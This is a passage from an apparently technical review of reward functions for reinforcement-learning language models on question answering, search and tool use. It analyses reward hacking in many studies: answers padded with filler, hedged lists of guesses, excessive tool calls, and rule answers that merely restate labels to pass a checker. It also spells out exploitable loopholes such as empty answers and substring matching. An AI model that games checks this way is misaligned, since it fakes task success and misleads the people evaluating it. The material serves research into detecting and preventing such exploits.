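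Strict scoring therefore seems to have done little harm on familiar kinds of questions. Perhaps the policy learned the answer format of these datasets, after which the two rules would mostly reward the same rollouts. Wang and colleagues say that exact match penalised essentially correct answers for small formatting differences. They do not mention normalising the strings first, so their version may have been stricter than the one in Search-R1.

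F1 did worse than exact match on four of the five sets, whereas in R1-Searcher it had led by 20.9 points. The choice of questions may be part of the reason. Removing questions that the larger model always or never solved should have reduced the number of zero-spread groups, and so weakened one of the main advantages of partial credit. In the last stage of training, LoongRL also dropped questions that the policy already solved in all eight attempts. But some groups probably still contained no right answer, because the first filter used a stronger model and questions that were not yet hidden. The paper reports no repeated runs for any of the rewards.

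The training data mattered at least as much as the reward. An exact-match reward with KeyChain data scored 3.0 points higher than a two-way matching reward without it.

### Better generalisation or a more acceptable form of answer

Two-way matching may have helped the policy generalise. Exact match trains the policy to reproduce the wording of three datasets built from Wikipedia, and that style may not suit questions about a novel or a research paper. Two-way matching accepts several wordings, so it encourages that style less.

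Alternatively, the two policies may find the right information equally often but present it differently. A policy trained on exact match might cut its answer to two words where QASPER expects a clause, and a scorer might reject that as incomplete. The evaluation would not necessarily be flawed, since the fuller answer could also be more useful to a reader. But the reward would then have improved how the policy writes answers rather than how well it reasons over long documents.

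The version without KeyChain data counts against the second explanation. It trained on the same two-way reward, so it should also have learned the more acceptable form, but it scored only 53.0 on NarrativeQA and 54.5 on QASPER, close to the model trained on exact match with KeyChain data. The evidence would be stronger if the team had trained a model on exact match without KeyChain data, because that model might have scored lower still.

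The judge-trained model's results count against the first explanation. A judge also accepts different wordings, yet the model trained with one did no better than the exact-match model on QASPER and only 1.3 points better on NarrativeQA.

On QASPER, the four alternative versions scored between 54.5 and 55.0, while the main model scored 63.6. Two-way matching and KeyChain data may help only when used together, but the main model may also have had a lucky run or more careful tuning. The gap averages 8 points over NarrativeQA and QASPER. Each set has 200 questions, so the sampling error on that average is at most about 3.5 points. The choice of test questions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but a difference between single training runs could.

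Input length does not explain the pattern well, because the gains appeared on inputs both well above the training length (NarrativeQA, which averages about 30,000 tokens) and well below it (QASPER, about 5,000).

### How the answers were scored

According to the LoongRL paper, its long-context evaluation follows that of *QwenLong-L1* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system for reasoning over long documents. In that evaluation, each answer received the higher of two scores, exact match and a verdict from the language model DeepSeek-V3. This is in effect a judge score, because a judge should also accept an answer identical to the reference. If the evaluation had used two-way matching, as training did, the model trained on that rule would have had an advantage.

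If this was the metric, it probably did not favour two-way matching, because it resembles the LLM-judge reward much more. Wang and colleagues used the same judge, DeepSeek-V3, for that reward, and the model trained on it still finished 5.5 points behind the one trained with two-way matching. A judge asked whether two answers are equivalent should also reject "President" for "President Richard Nixon".

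It is unclear whether *LoongRL* also took its metric for these five question sets from QwenLong-L1, since its reference to QwenLong-L1 could cover only the choice of sets. The appendix describes the settings for other benchmarks but names no metric for these five, and it mentions DeepSeek-V3 as a judge only for the reward comparison.

The published scores are ambiguous too. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has identical scores on all five sets in both papers, which suggests that Wang and colleagues copied them and considered the two evaluations comparable. But DeepSeek-R1 scores 7.4 points higher on NarrativeQA and 8.4 higher on QASPER in *LoongRL* than in *QwenLong-L1*, while its other three scores differ by no more than 2.3. A more lenient scorer or a newer version of the model could explain the higher scores. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's scores on the same two sets differ by less than 1.5 points, which makes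 a more lenient scorer for the whole table less likely.

### Wrong answers that earn full reward

Two-way matching rewards lists of guesses and fragments of the reference. It accepts more wrong answers if the program compares characters instead of whole words.

| Reference | Answer | Reward by character | Reward by whole word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1837 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 June 1837 | June | 1 | 1 |
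| 20 June 1837 | 20 June 1837 or 28 June 1838 | 1 | 1 |
| no | I don't know | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes or no | 1 | 1 |

"I don't know" earns the reward in the fourth row because "know" contains "no". HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA both include yes-or-no questions, so this could happen in training.

A direct implementation of the rule would give an empty box full reward on every question, because most programming languages treat the empty string as part of every string. Normalisation can create the same problem. If the program deletes "the" before comparing, the answer "the" becomes empty and matches every reference.

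Long inputs also make it easier to pad an answer. The reference often appears word for word in one of the documents, so the policy could copy a promising passage into the box without working out which part answers the question. R1-Searcher++ limited answers to ten words for a similar reason. LoongRL's only stated limit is 4,096 tokens for the whole output, about a quarter as long as a training input.

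GRPO would reinforce any of these answers that the policy tried. If one rollout in a group of eight leaves the box empty and earns 1 while the other seven are wrong, its advantage is +2.65, which makes an empty box more likely. If the other seven are right, all eight earn 1, so their advantages are zero and the answer reward has no effect on the policy.

The formula in the paper includes no normalisation, minimum length, word-boundary check or exception for empty answers. The public training code may contain checks that the formula leaves out. The documentation in the repository, rStar-RL's *LoongRL*, lists a reward function for long-context questions but describes no safeguards. Wang and colleagues do not report testing any of these loopholes or measuring the length of the boxed answers. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 conference slides on *LoongRL*, the length of a full response grows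 from 200 to 1,400 tokens during training, which the team attributes to deeper thinking. These lengths include the reasoning, so they do not show whether the answers themselves grew.

There is some indirect evidence that the policy did not exploit the rule much. In one printed example, the main model answers a question about the destination of some space missions with just "the Sun". If a judge scored the evaluation, a model that mostly gave fragments or empty boxes could not have averaged 72.4. The policy also started as an instruction-tuned model that already gave sensible answers, and it trained for only 328 steps.

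Fragments also seem to be rare in a model not trained to produce them. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) rescored an untrained model's answers to 35,821 factual questions, no longer accepting an answer just because the reference contained it. Only 457 answers (1.3%) had been accepted for that reason alone, and some of those may have been acceptable short forms. But this test covered only finished answers, and a policy rewarded for fragments could learn to produce many more.

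### Why the team chose a rule over a judge

Wang and colleagues rejected a language-model judge because training on long inputs already takes a lot of compute, and a judge would be another model to run throughout. They also considered a judge open to reward hacking. They present their rule as a way to limit hacking while still accepting varied answers, and cite the success of rule-based rewards in mathematics and programming.

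That precedent supports exact match better than two-way matching. A rule that checks a final number is hard to exploit because it accepts very few strings. Two-way matching is also a fixed rule, but it accepts every fragment of the reference and every text that contains the reference. The paper says two-way matching maintains high precision, meaning it seldom accepts wrong answers, but does not report how often it accepted one.

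The QwenLong-L1 team, whose training reward also combined exact match with a judge, worried more about a strict rule rejecting right answers. They used a small judge of 1.5 billion parameters to limit compute, and took the higher of the two scores. Exact match could therefore correct the judge when it rejected a right answer, but not when it accepted a wrong one.

### What later long-context systems kept

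In *MAVEN*, Gao and Marttinen (2026) keep only one direction of LoongRL's rule, so an answer earns 1 if it contains the reference. This no longer rewards empty answers or fragments of the reference, but it still rewards lists that include the reference. Like LoongRL, their system uses GRPO with eight rollouts and draws most of its training questions from the same three multi-hop sets. Gao and Marttinen do not compare the two versions of the rule.

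Most of MAVEN's improvement came from its additional rewards for collecting useful evidence and discarding misleading passages. For a 14-billion-parameter model, training on the answer reward alone raised the score on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test over long documents, from 38.3 to 38.8. With the evidence rewards, it reached 43.5.

In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) explain why rewarding only the answer may teach a policy so little. If a question needs several passages, finding one of them helps only when the policy has also found the others. Suppose a question needs four passages and the policy selects each independently with a probability of 0.3. It selects the other three together only 2.7% of the time, so it seldom gets credit for selecting the fourth. LoongRL's four rewards all score only the final answer, so none of them addresses this problem.

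Chen and colleagues give partial credit for the evidence instead. The policy lists the passages it is using, and the program compares the list with the passages known to be necessary. The reward is an F-score that gives recall more weight than precision. It includes precision because recall alone would give full marks for listing every passage. With this F-score, if 4 of 64 passages are necessary, listing all 64 scores 0.25.

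Most of this evidence credit depends on the answer being right. With perfect evidence, a right answer earns 2 in total and a wrong one earns 0.1. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 38.6 on LongBench v2, compared with 32.4 when trained on the answer alone and 33.0 without training. The model did worse when Chen and colleagues gave full evidence credit whether or not the answer was right. It also did worse when wrong answers earned no evidence credit, which they attribute to too little signal early in training.

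## MaskSearch and ZeroSearch: long answers and lists of guesses

LoongRL's reward has several loopholes, but its team does not report the policy using any of them. The policy did exploit its reward in MaskSearch, a search agent that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab presented in May 2025. It filled its answers with irrelevant text when the team rewarded token recall, then listed guesses instead when they added a penalty for long answers. ZeroSearch, from the same lab and month, reports long answers under exact match, which is puzzling because one extra word should reduce the score to zero.

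### Three rewards for the same agent

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, first train a model to fill gaps in Wikipedia passages by searching, and then to answer HotpotQA questions. Half of the reward is for following the output format and half is for the answer. They compared three ways of scoring the answer:

- token recall
- token recall minus a length penalty
- a verdict of 0 or 1 from an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct

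With |*a*| for the length of the answer and |*g*| for the length of the reference, the penalty is

0.2 × min(max(log₂(|*a*| / 8|*g*|), 0), 4).

An answer up to eight times as long as the reference receives no length penalty. Beyond that, each doubling in length adds 0.2 to the penalty, up to 0.8 at 128 times the reference's length. If the reference is a two-word name, the policy can write 16 words without a penalty.

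The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 16 rollouts per question and no penalty for drifting from the original model. The prompt asked for an answer "without detailed illustrations", but the policy trained with recall as the reward still padded its answers.

### How much the exploits cost

The judge-trained model scored 34.71 and 19.48 higher than the other two, presumably plain recall and penalised recall in that order. Wu and colleagues do not name the metric in the text, but it is probably the percentage of development-set answers that the Qwen judge accepted, since they say the recall-trained model declined "under model-based evaluation". If so, the length penalty recovered about 15 of the 35 percentage points by which plain recall trailed the judge-trained model.

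The same judge model apparently supplied both the reward and the evaluation, which favours the model trained on its rewards. The 2025 study *From Accuracy to Robustness* also found that policies training on mathematics can learn to fool model-based checkers. A second judge, or a human check of a few hundred answers, would have made the size of the gap more convincing.

The gap also may not measure how often each policy found the right answer. The judge's instructions for the training reward are to reject answers that list several candidates, even if one is right. If the evaluation used the same instructions, a policy that found the right answer but added four other names would have scored 0 for that question.

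The paper prints no answer from either exploiting policy, but the judge's instructions include sample answers that show the problem. The samples answer a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, and the reference answer is "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama". The scores below count repeated words.

| Sample answer | Verdict in the instructions | Recall | Recall with penalty | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
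| Malia and Sasha | correct | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Malia | incorrect | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Malia, Sasha, Susan, and Sasha Obama or Malia Obama, or Natasha Marian, or Einstein | incorrect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The list that includes Einstein gets full marks on recall, while the good short answer gets only 0.60. The penalty doesn't change this, because the list has 14 words and the penalty applies only above 40. The short answer scores higher on F1.

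It is also unclear whether the team compared the rewards on HotpotQA or on the gap-filling task, where recall could be even easier to exploit. In the paper's gap-filling example, the model has to return a whole 39-word passage, including 8 words that were hidden. If the scorer compares whole passages, a model that copies the question back without filling the gaps gets a recall of 31/39, or 0.79. The length penalty would not start until the answer reached 312 words.

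### Why the penalty produced lists

Extra words can't lower recall, so without a penalty for them, the policy doesn't need to identify which words matter. It can copy a whole retrieved passage and get full recall if the passage contains the answer.

Because the penalty limits space, a word is worth adding if it is likely to be in the reference and the answer doesn't already contain it. The names of the second and third most likely candidates meet both conditions, which background text rarely does.

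Suppose the policy gives three two-word names probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the correct answer, and a 100-word passage mentions all three. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that the correct answer is a name not in the passage. None of the names share words with each other or with the rest of the passage.

| Answer | Words | Expected recall | Expected reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
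| The likeliest name | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The likeliest name and ten words of filler | 12 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All three names | 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The whole passage | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Without the penalty, copying the passage earns as much reward as listing the names and takes less work. With it, this kind of padding earns less than a single guess, but hedging with a list of names still earns its full reward.

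The policy can fit eight two-word names within the allowance if it leaves out "or". A ninth would incur a penalty of about 0.03, so adding it would still raise the expected reward if it had more than a 3% chance of being right. The penalty therefore limits the list only after the policy has included nearly every plausible candidate.

GRPO-style training makes it easy for a model to learn to list guesses. Suppose 15 rollouts give the likeliest name and the sixteenth lists the two likeliest. If the first name is right, all 16 score 1 and the group provides no learning signal. If the second is right, only the list scores, and its advantage is +3.87. If neither is right, every rollout scores 0. The update therefore sometimes strongly encourages the list and never discourages it. Under F1, the list would at least score lower than the single guess whenever the first name was right.

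### The puzzle in ZeroSearch

*ZeroSearch* trains a search agent on results written by a second language model instead of a search engine, which saves the cost of a commercial search service. It uses F1 as the reward because, in preliminary experiments, exact match "often led to reward hacking". The policy wrote excessively long answers, which raised the chance of including the correct one.

This should not work under the strict definition, because a longer text that contains the reference earns nothing. Other experiments also show no sign of such an exploit. In Search-R1++, the policy trained on exact match gave shorter answers than the one trained on F1. R1-Searcher's exact-match model never surrounded the reference with extra words on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

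The early runs most likely used a containment reward labelled exact match. The motive that *ZeroSearch* describes makes sense only if including the answer is enough to earn the reward, and some researchers do call containment a soft form of exact match. Copying would also have worked unusually well here, because the prompt for the model that writes the search results includes the reference answer and asks for five documents of about 30 words each. A policy that copied all five useful documents into its answer would often have included the reference word for word. However, the paper defines exact match strictly when it describes its evaluation, which is evidence against this explanation.

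The scorer might instead have accepted a match in any of several tagged answers. A policy could then have submitted many short guesses in one long response, and one could have matched exactly. For this to work, generation would have to continue after the first answer. Search-R1's system does not allow that, and *ZeroSearch* follows Search-R1's template.

A third possibility is that the long answers persisted even though they scored 0. If every rollout for a question is too long and scores 0, the answer reward doesn't favor shorter ones. But any short answer that did match would be strongly reinforced, so long answers should become less common as training goes on. The team would also have had to mistake a failure to learn for an exploit.

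The available evidence does not show whether the reward in the preliminary runs was strict exact match or containment. Neither the paper nor the *ZeroSearch* project page gives scores, sample answers or scoring code for those runs. The final system's reward function would not settle the question, because the team had switched to F1 by then. The remark is therefore poor evidence against strict exact match. If the reward was containment, the remark is consistent with the long answers that the R1-Searcher team saw.

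The main experiments in *ZeroSearch* don't test the choice of reward either, because the team trained every reinforcement-learning baseline on F1, including Search-R1. They do show that F1 kept many answers short. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 40.9% on strict exact match over seven question sets, so at least that share of its answers had no padding or second guess. F1 strongly discourages copying long passages, because a 150-word answer that contains a two-word reference scores only 0.03.

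### What simple defences leave open

A tighter word limit would stop more lists, but it would also reject good answers. The limit has to be less than twice the length of the reference to exclude a second date as long as the first. For "20 June 1837", that means at most five words. This limit would reject "Victoria became queen on 20 June 1837", which has seven words, but accept the hedge "20 or 28 June 1837", which has five. R1-Searcher++'s fixed limit of ten words accepts the sentence but leaves room for several names.

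A precision term, as in F1, lowers the reward for every extra word instead of only those beyond a limit. This removes the incentive to give long lists, though a bare list of two names can still have a higher expected score than one guess when the policy is unsure.

*GRASP* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter search agent with GRPO and combines F1 with two rules about the tags that mark a final answer. The scorer uses only the last tagged answer in a response. If the response contains more than ten opening tags or more than ten closing tags, the answer score cannot exceed 0.25. This cap is meant to stop the policy from submitting many candidates in one response to "brute-force token-level F1".

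The two rules overlap because a scorer that reads only the last answer gives no reward for earlier ones. The cap therefore matters mainly when the program extracts the answer wrongly, for example because tags are nested or unclosed. Neither rule affects a list inside a single pair of tags, as in the MaskSearch judge's example. The cap also doesn't affect a response with ten tagged answers.

A cap of 0.25 may be a weak deterrent in GRPO, which standardises rewards within each group. If every other answer in the group scores 0, an answer that scores 0.25 gets the same advantage as one that scores 1. Setting the answer score to 0 instead would avoid this.

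*GRASP* also gives a small bonus for finishing in fewer turns, but only if the answer's F1 is above 0.5, a condition meant to prevent early guessing. This excludes a list of three equally long names with one right, which scores exactly 0.50. A list of two with one right still qualifies, as does a wrong date such as "20 June 1830", because both score 0.67.

The finished agent does not seem to have relied on lists of guesses. On HotpotQA, an LLM judge accepted 71% of its answers and 53% matched a reference exactly, so about three-quarters of the accepted answers had no extra words. But Gandhi and colleagues did not train a version without the tag rules, and F1 alone might have produced the same result.

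A program could also look for lists directly, by rejecting answers that contain commas or the word "or". That would catch many lists, but a policy could leave out the separators, as F1 already encourages it to do. The rule would also reject "McComb, Mississippi", which is a single place. Rejecting "and" as well would exclude correct answers that are lists, such as the full names of Obama's two daughters.

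## Recall rewards when the answer is a list

The question about Obama's daughters has two correct names, so an answer that gives one of them is half right. By contrast, "20 June 1830" is wrong, even though it shares two words with the date of Victoria's accession. When a question has several correct items, partial credit can measure real progress. Exact match gives an answer with four of the five correct items the same 0 as an answer with none.

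Recall, precision and F1 apply to the items in a list as they do to words. Recall is the share of correct items that the answer includes, and precision is the share of the answer's items that are correct.

When recall is the only reward, a policy does best by listing every item it can. F1 also penalizes wrong items. If the length of the reference list is fixed, adding an item raises the expected F1 only when its chance of being correct is more than half the current expected F1. At an expected F1 of 0.8, an item is worth adding only if it is more than 40% likely to be correct. At an expected F1 of 0.2, the threshold is 10%, so F1 does little to discourage guessing while the policy is still weak.

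### A chemistry agent that kept calling tools

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer chemistry questions with software tools. A typical question requires the model to look up a compound's database number and then use it to get the compound's molecular weight. Each question comes with a reference chain of two to six tool calls, 3.15 on average. Recall is measured over these calls, not over parts of the final answer.

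The team defined several rewards, all computed by a program:

- **Tool recall** is the share of the reference tools that the policy used, whatever arguments it gave them. A second version uses F1.
- **Call recall** counts a reference call only if the policy used the right tool with the right arguments.
- **Call F1** adds precision to call recall and counts repeated calls as extra items.
- **Value inclusion** is the share of the values returned by the reference calls that appear word for word in the final answer.
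- **The hybrid reward** is the average of a tool reward and value inclusion.

They compared call recall with the F1 rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 100 steps, using GRPO with five rollouts per question and no supervised training beforehand. The scores below are percentages based on tool names only.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | F1 | Calls per question | Rollouts with no answer |
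|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 86.17 | 85.09 | 85.62 | not given | not given |
| Call recall | 98.25 | 19.70 | 32.82 | 18.33 | 97.0% |
| Call F1 | 89.98 | 94.33 | 92.11 | about 3.1 | 0.0% |

The recall-trained policy found almost every reference tool by making nearly six times as many calls as it needed. Dariani and colleagues describe this as calling everything. About half of the calls repeated a tool the policy had already used, so it used about nine different tools per question. Some of the repeats may have been attempts to find the right arguments, since the reward did not penalize wrong attempts.

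The paper reports that adding precision to the reward raised tool F1 from 32.82 to 95.38. However, the 95.38 comes from a different F1 reward than the one closest to call recall, which reached 92.11. The untrained model already scored 85.62, so most of the difference comes from avoiding the drop caused by rewarding recall alone.

Adding precision also got the policy to answer. Neither call recall nor call F1 depends on the final answer, but giving one ends the rollout. Under recall, this gives up the chance to make more calls, while under F1 it lets the policy avoid unnecessary ones. However, a policy can choose the right tools and still answer incorrectly. An LLM judge accepted 60.0% of the answers after training on call F1, up from 54.0% before training but below the 65.5% after supervised training alone, which included examples of complete answers.

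Scoring the final answer as well did not help. The hybrid reward was the least stable of the three F1 rewards, which Dariani and colleagues attribute to comparing values word for word. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the right value, so the answer check produced the same kind of false negatives as an exact-match reward.

### An exact checker with the wrong weights

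A precision term does not prevent padding if its weight is too small. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security gateway had allowed or blocked a request. The gateway applies fixed rules to ten features of the request, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. The model doesn't see the rules, but it can test altered requests (probes) and ask whether a set of features is enough to determine the decision.

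The correct answer is a minimal sufficient reason. A set of features is sufficient if every request with the same values for those features gets the same decision, and minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. In one example, the gateway blocked an email that contained credentials and was going to a public website. The tool, the destination and the credentials were enough to force the block. The request also contained personal data and came from a session with two earlier violations, but a minimal answer leaves both out. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can check every answer without error.

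The first reward was

The reward is 0.10 × answered + 0.05 × unforced + 0.25 × recall + 0.15 × precision + 0.25 × sufficient + 0.20 × exact − 0.01 × number of probes.

"Unforced" means the model gave its answer before it ran out of turns, and "exact" means the answer was a minimal sufficient reason. Within 25 training steps, the policy was padding its answers. On 24 requests used to track progress, the share of exact answers fell from 58% to 33%, and the average surplus over the smallest correct set rose from 0.5 to 2.0 features. The reward still rose by 0.012. The 25-percentage-point drop in exact answers lowered the reward by 0.05, so the other terms must have raised it by about 0.06.

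The corrected reward was

The reward is 0.05 × answered + 0.05 × unforced + 0.10 × recall + 0.15 × precision + 0.15 × sufficient + 0.50 × exact − 0.05 × surplus − 0.005 × number of probes.

Suppose a request has one minimal reason, made up of three features, and the policy answers in time without using probes. If a missing feature counts as zero surplus, the two rewards are:

| Features in the answer | First reward | Corrected reward |
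|---|---|---|
| The three needed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The three needed and one more | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| The three needed and two more | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| All ten | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Two of the three needed | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Every padded answer scores less than the minimal one under the corrected reward. This was already true under the first reward, although Arunkumar and colleagues present it as the result of the correction. The correction increased the penalty for one extra feature from 0.24 to 0.59, of which 0.50 is the lost credit for exactness.

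The first reward encouraged padding because leaving out a needed feature lowered the score more than twice as much as adding an unnecessary one. Suppose two features are clearly needed and a third might be. Including the third gives the higher expected score if the chance that it is needed is above 32% under the first reward, or above 47% under the corrected one. The policy could have resolved the uncertainty by dropping each feature in turn and testing whether the rest were still sufficient, which takes ten checks, but it had not learned to do this reliably.

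The correction did not reliably make the model better at the task. Exact answers rose from 63% to 83% on the 24 tracking requests, but only from 53% to 56% on 64 held-out ones, a difference well within chance. A second run with the same reward, started from another copy of the model, collapsed to 6% exact answers and listed an average of 3.5 too many features. Its reward fell too, so the collapse was not reward hacking.

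### LongTraceRL: credit only when the answer is correct

Another way to limit the exploit is to give partial credit only to rollouts with a correct final answer. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to questions about long collections of documents. Each question follows a chain of eight links between Wikipedia articles. One chain runs through the Marinid dynasty, the Emirate of Granada and its last ruler, Muhammad XII, before reaching the answer, "Genil". The people, places and events along the chain are the gold entities.

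An LLM judge scores the final answer as 0 or 1. A program then calculates the share of the gold entities that appear anywhere in the response and divides it by the highest share in the group of eight rollouts, so the best response gets 1. The reward is

0.7 × answer score + 0.3 × entity score if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

The entity score measures only recall, so it doesn't penalize naming irrelevant entities. Lin and colleagues expected the policy to learn to list entities from the documents instead of reasoning about them if wrong answers could also receive this score. They tested this with a version that applied the same weights to every rollout. The scores are averages over five long-document benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model.

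| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 53.3 |
| Answer only | 53.7 |
| Answer and entities, for every rollout | 57.1 |
| Answer and entities, for correct answers only | 59.0 |

Restricting partial credit to correct answers raised the score by 1.9 points compared with giving it to every rollout. But giving it to every rollout was still 3.4 points better than giving none, so the supposedly exploitable reward helped overall. The 1.9-point gain came almost entirely from two of the five benchmarks. On one of the other three, the two versions tied, and on another the unrestricted reward scored 1.4 points higher. The paper reports one score per version, from the best checkpoint, so part of the difference could be chance.

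The evidence that the policy listed entities is also indirect. Lin and colleagues infer this behaviour from the training curves, in which the unrestricted version had lower answer and entity scores but ended with a higher total reward. The higher total can be explained without any change in behaviour, because that version also gives credit to wrong answers. If the policy had been listing every entity it saw, its entity score should have gone up, not down.

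A correct answer earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.3, so naming entities can never make a wrong answer outscore a correct one. But when all eight answers are wrong, GRPO with the unrestricted version reinforces the response that names the most gold entities, and can do so as strongly as it would a lone correct answer. The restriction gives every response in such a group the same reward, which prevents this exploit but also removes the help that partial credit was meant to provide on hard questions.

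Giving wrong answers a small amount of credit might be a better compromise. A small amount worked best in *LongRLVR*, which gave the credit for identifying the right passages, but *LongTraceRL* did not test this. *LongRLVR*'s passage score also included precision, which may have made it harder to exploit.

The restriction doesn't stop a policy from adding entities to a correct answer. When Lin and colleagues raised the weight of the entity score from 0.3 to 0.5, the average fell from 59.0 to 57.1. They think this reflects a shift towards merely mentioning entities. With the weight at 0.3, responses grew until, around step 120, many reached the 32,000-token limit before giving an answer. Those rollouts received no reward, and the policy went back to shorter responses.

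### S3-R1: credit for the documents found

Recall can be safer when the policy has to find the items instead of just naming them. In *S3-R1*, Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent on MuSiQue with the reward

(exact match + document recall) / 2,

where document recall is the share of the necessary documents that its searches returned. Wrong answers get this credit too. If the agent finds every document but gives the wrong answer, it earns 0.5, the same as if it had answered correctly from memory without finding any.

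The agent can't raise this score by padding its answer, because only the search engine's results count. It could search more than it needs to, since an extra search never lowers recall. But each rollout allows at most five searches, each returning five documents, and this limit partly replaces a precision term. Without it, the agent would have the same reason to keep searching as the chemistry agent had to keep calling tools.

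The agent did much better than a version of Search-R1 that Goel and colleagues trained on the same questions. Its exact match on a single attempt was 0.317 against 0.254 on MuSiQue, and 0.441 against 0.298 on HotpotQA, which it had not trained on. These figures leave out the additional questions they generated for their full system. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because they also changed how the algorithm clips its updates and their Search-R1 runs were prone to collapse.

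The document scores suggest that the agent became more consistent at finding documents it could already find, but gained little ability to find others. On MuSiQue, average recall on a single attempt was 60.5% for the new agent and 53.8% for Search-R1. With eight attempts per question, both reached 69.9%.

### Checklists for longer answers

Longer answers have the same problem when the reward is the share of checklist items they satisfy. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with this reward. Checklist recall rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became almost four times as long. In comparisons scored by an LLM judge, they beat the original model's answers only 3.1% of the time.

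The alternative, FORK, combines recall with precision, defined as the share of sentences that are necessary and factually correct. Recall was slightly lower, at 32.5%, but the judge preferred FORK's answers 68.0% of the time. Combining the two as F1 worked better than a simple average, which let the policy make up for low recall with high precision. Adding "every part is needed" and "every claim is correct" to the checklist barely helped, and the judge preferred those answers only 4.3% of the time.

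### Listing the examples under a yes-or-no checker

A policy can also exploit a checker that gives no partial credit. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a general rule explaining the labels. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is that trains with a red car go east. The checker accepts a rule only if it matches every eastbound train and no westbound ones.

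Some models repeated the labels, stating that train 0 is eastbound and train 1 is westbound. Others wrote the list in the form of a rule, such as that a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1, where each car belongs to only one train. These answers pass the check but can't be used to classify a new train.

The repairs that worked for recall rewards would not help here. The list of labels has perfect recall and precision, since it includes every eastbound train and no westbound ones. Giving credit only for correct answers would not help either, because the fault is in the checker, which accepts the list as correct.

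Helff and colleagues detect the shortcut by renaming the trains and cars, keeping their colours and other properties, and checking the model's original answer against the renamed examples. The rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original examples but fails on the renamed ones.

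On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut 368 times and GPT-5 only 4 times. About 90% of GPT-5 Nano's shortcuts were on the harder half of the tasks. Models the team classed as not trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, including GPT-4o, never took it, though for OpenAI's models this classification is presumed. The later *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* lists many reasoning models with no shortcuts, among them GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce this behaviour.

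A training experiment gives more direct evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renamed examples, tracking both scores out of 10. With the original checker, the scores separated around step 250, and the original score ended about 3.5 points higher. The score on renamed examples had levelled off, so the policy was earning more reward without getting better at finding rules. In the copy trained with the renamed examples, the gap stayed near zero.

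The paper doesn't explicitly state that the training reward was all-or-nothing, though the checker gave all-or-nothing verdicts in the tests. The shortcut doesn't depend on partial credit, because a complete list of labels fully passes the original check.

Renaming removes the reward for lists of names, but some rules that fail to generalise would still pass. A policy could describe each eastbound train by its properties and join the descriptions with "or", as in "one red car, or two short blue cars". That answer would pass both checks if no westbound train fitted any of the descriptions.

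## Scores from a model: graded probabilities and yes-or-no judges

F1 gives the wrong date "20 June 1830" a higher score than the correct sentence "Victoria became queen on 20 June 1837" because it counts matching words without considering their meaning. A language model can usually identify the correct answer, so some researchers use one to score answers. They either turn the model's probabilities into a graded reward or use its yes-or-no verdict. The yes-or-no method can accept a paraphrase while keeping the reward at 0 or 1.

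### Conditional Expectation Reward

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use the policy itself as the scorer. An answer's score is the probability that the policy would write the reference after the kind of reasoning that leads it to that answer. The calculation has four steps:

1. The policy attempts the question several times (16 in the main experiments), which gives pieces of reasoning *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, each followed by an answer.
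2. For each piece of reasoning, the program calculates the probability that the policy would follow it with the reference *g*.
3. It does the same for the answer *a* that it is scoring.
4. It averages the probabilities from step 2, giving more weight to reasoning that is more likely to lead to *a*.

As a formula, with π(*a* | *sⱼ*) for the probability of writing *a* after reasoning *sⱼ*,

CER(*a*) = Σⱼ π(*a* | *sⱼ*) π(*g* | *sⱼ*) / Σⱼ π(*a* | *sⱼ*).

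Suppose the policy reaches the right date in half of its reasoning attempts about Victoria. After those attempts, it writes "20 June 1837" with probability 0.6 and "June 20, 1837" with probability 0.4. In the other half, it gets the year wrong in its reasoning, then writes "20 June 1830" with probability 0.9 and the correct "20 June 1837" with probability 0.1.

| Answer | Share of rollouts | EM | F1 | CER |
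|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1837 | 0.35 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| June 20, 1837 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20 June 1830 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

The wrong year earns much less than under F1, because the reasoning behind it seldom leads to the reference. The date in American format earns slightly more than the reference itself, because the policy writes that format only after sound reasoning but sometimes writes the reference after bad reasoning.

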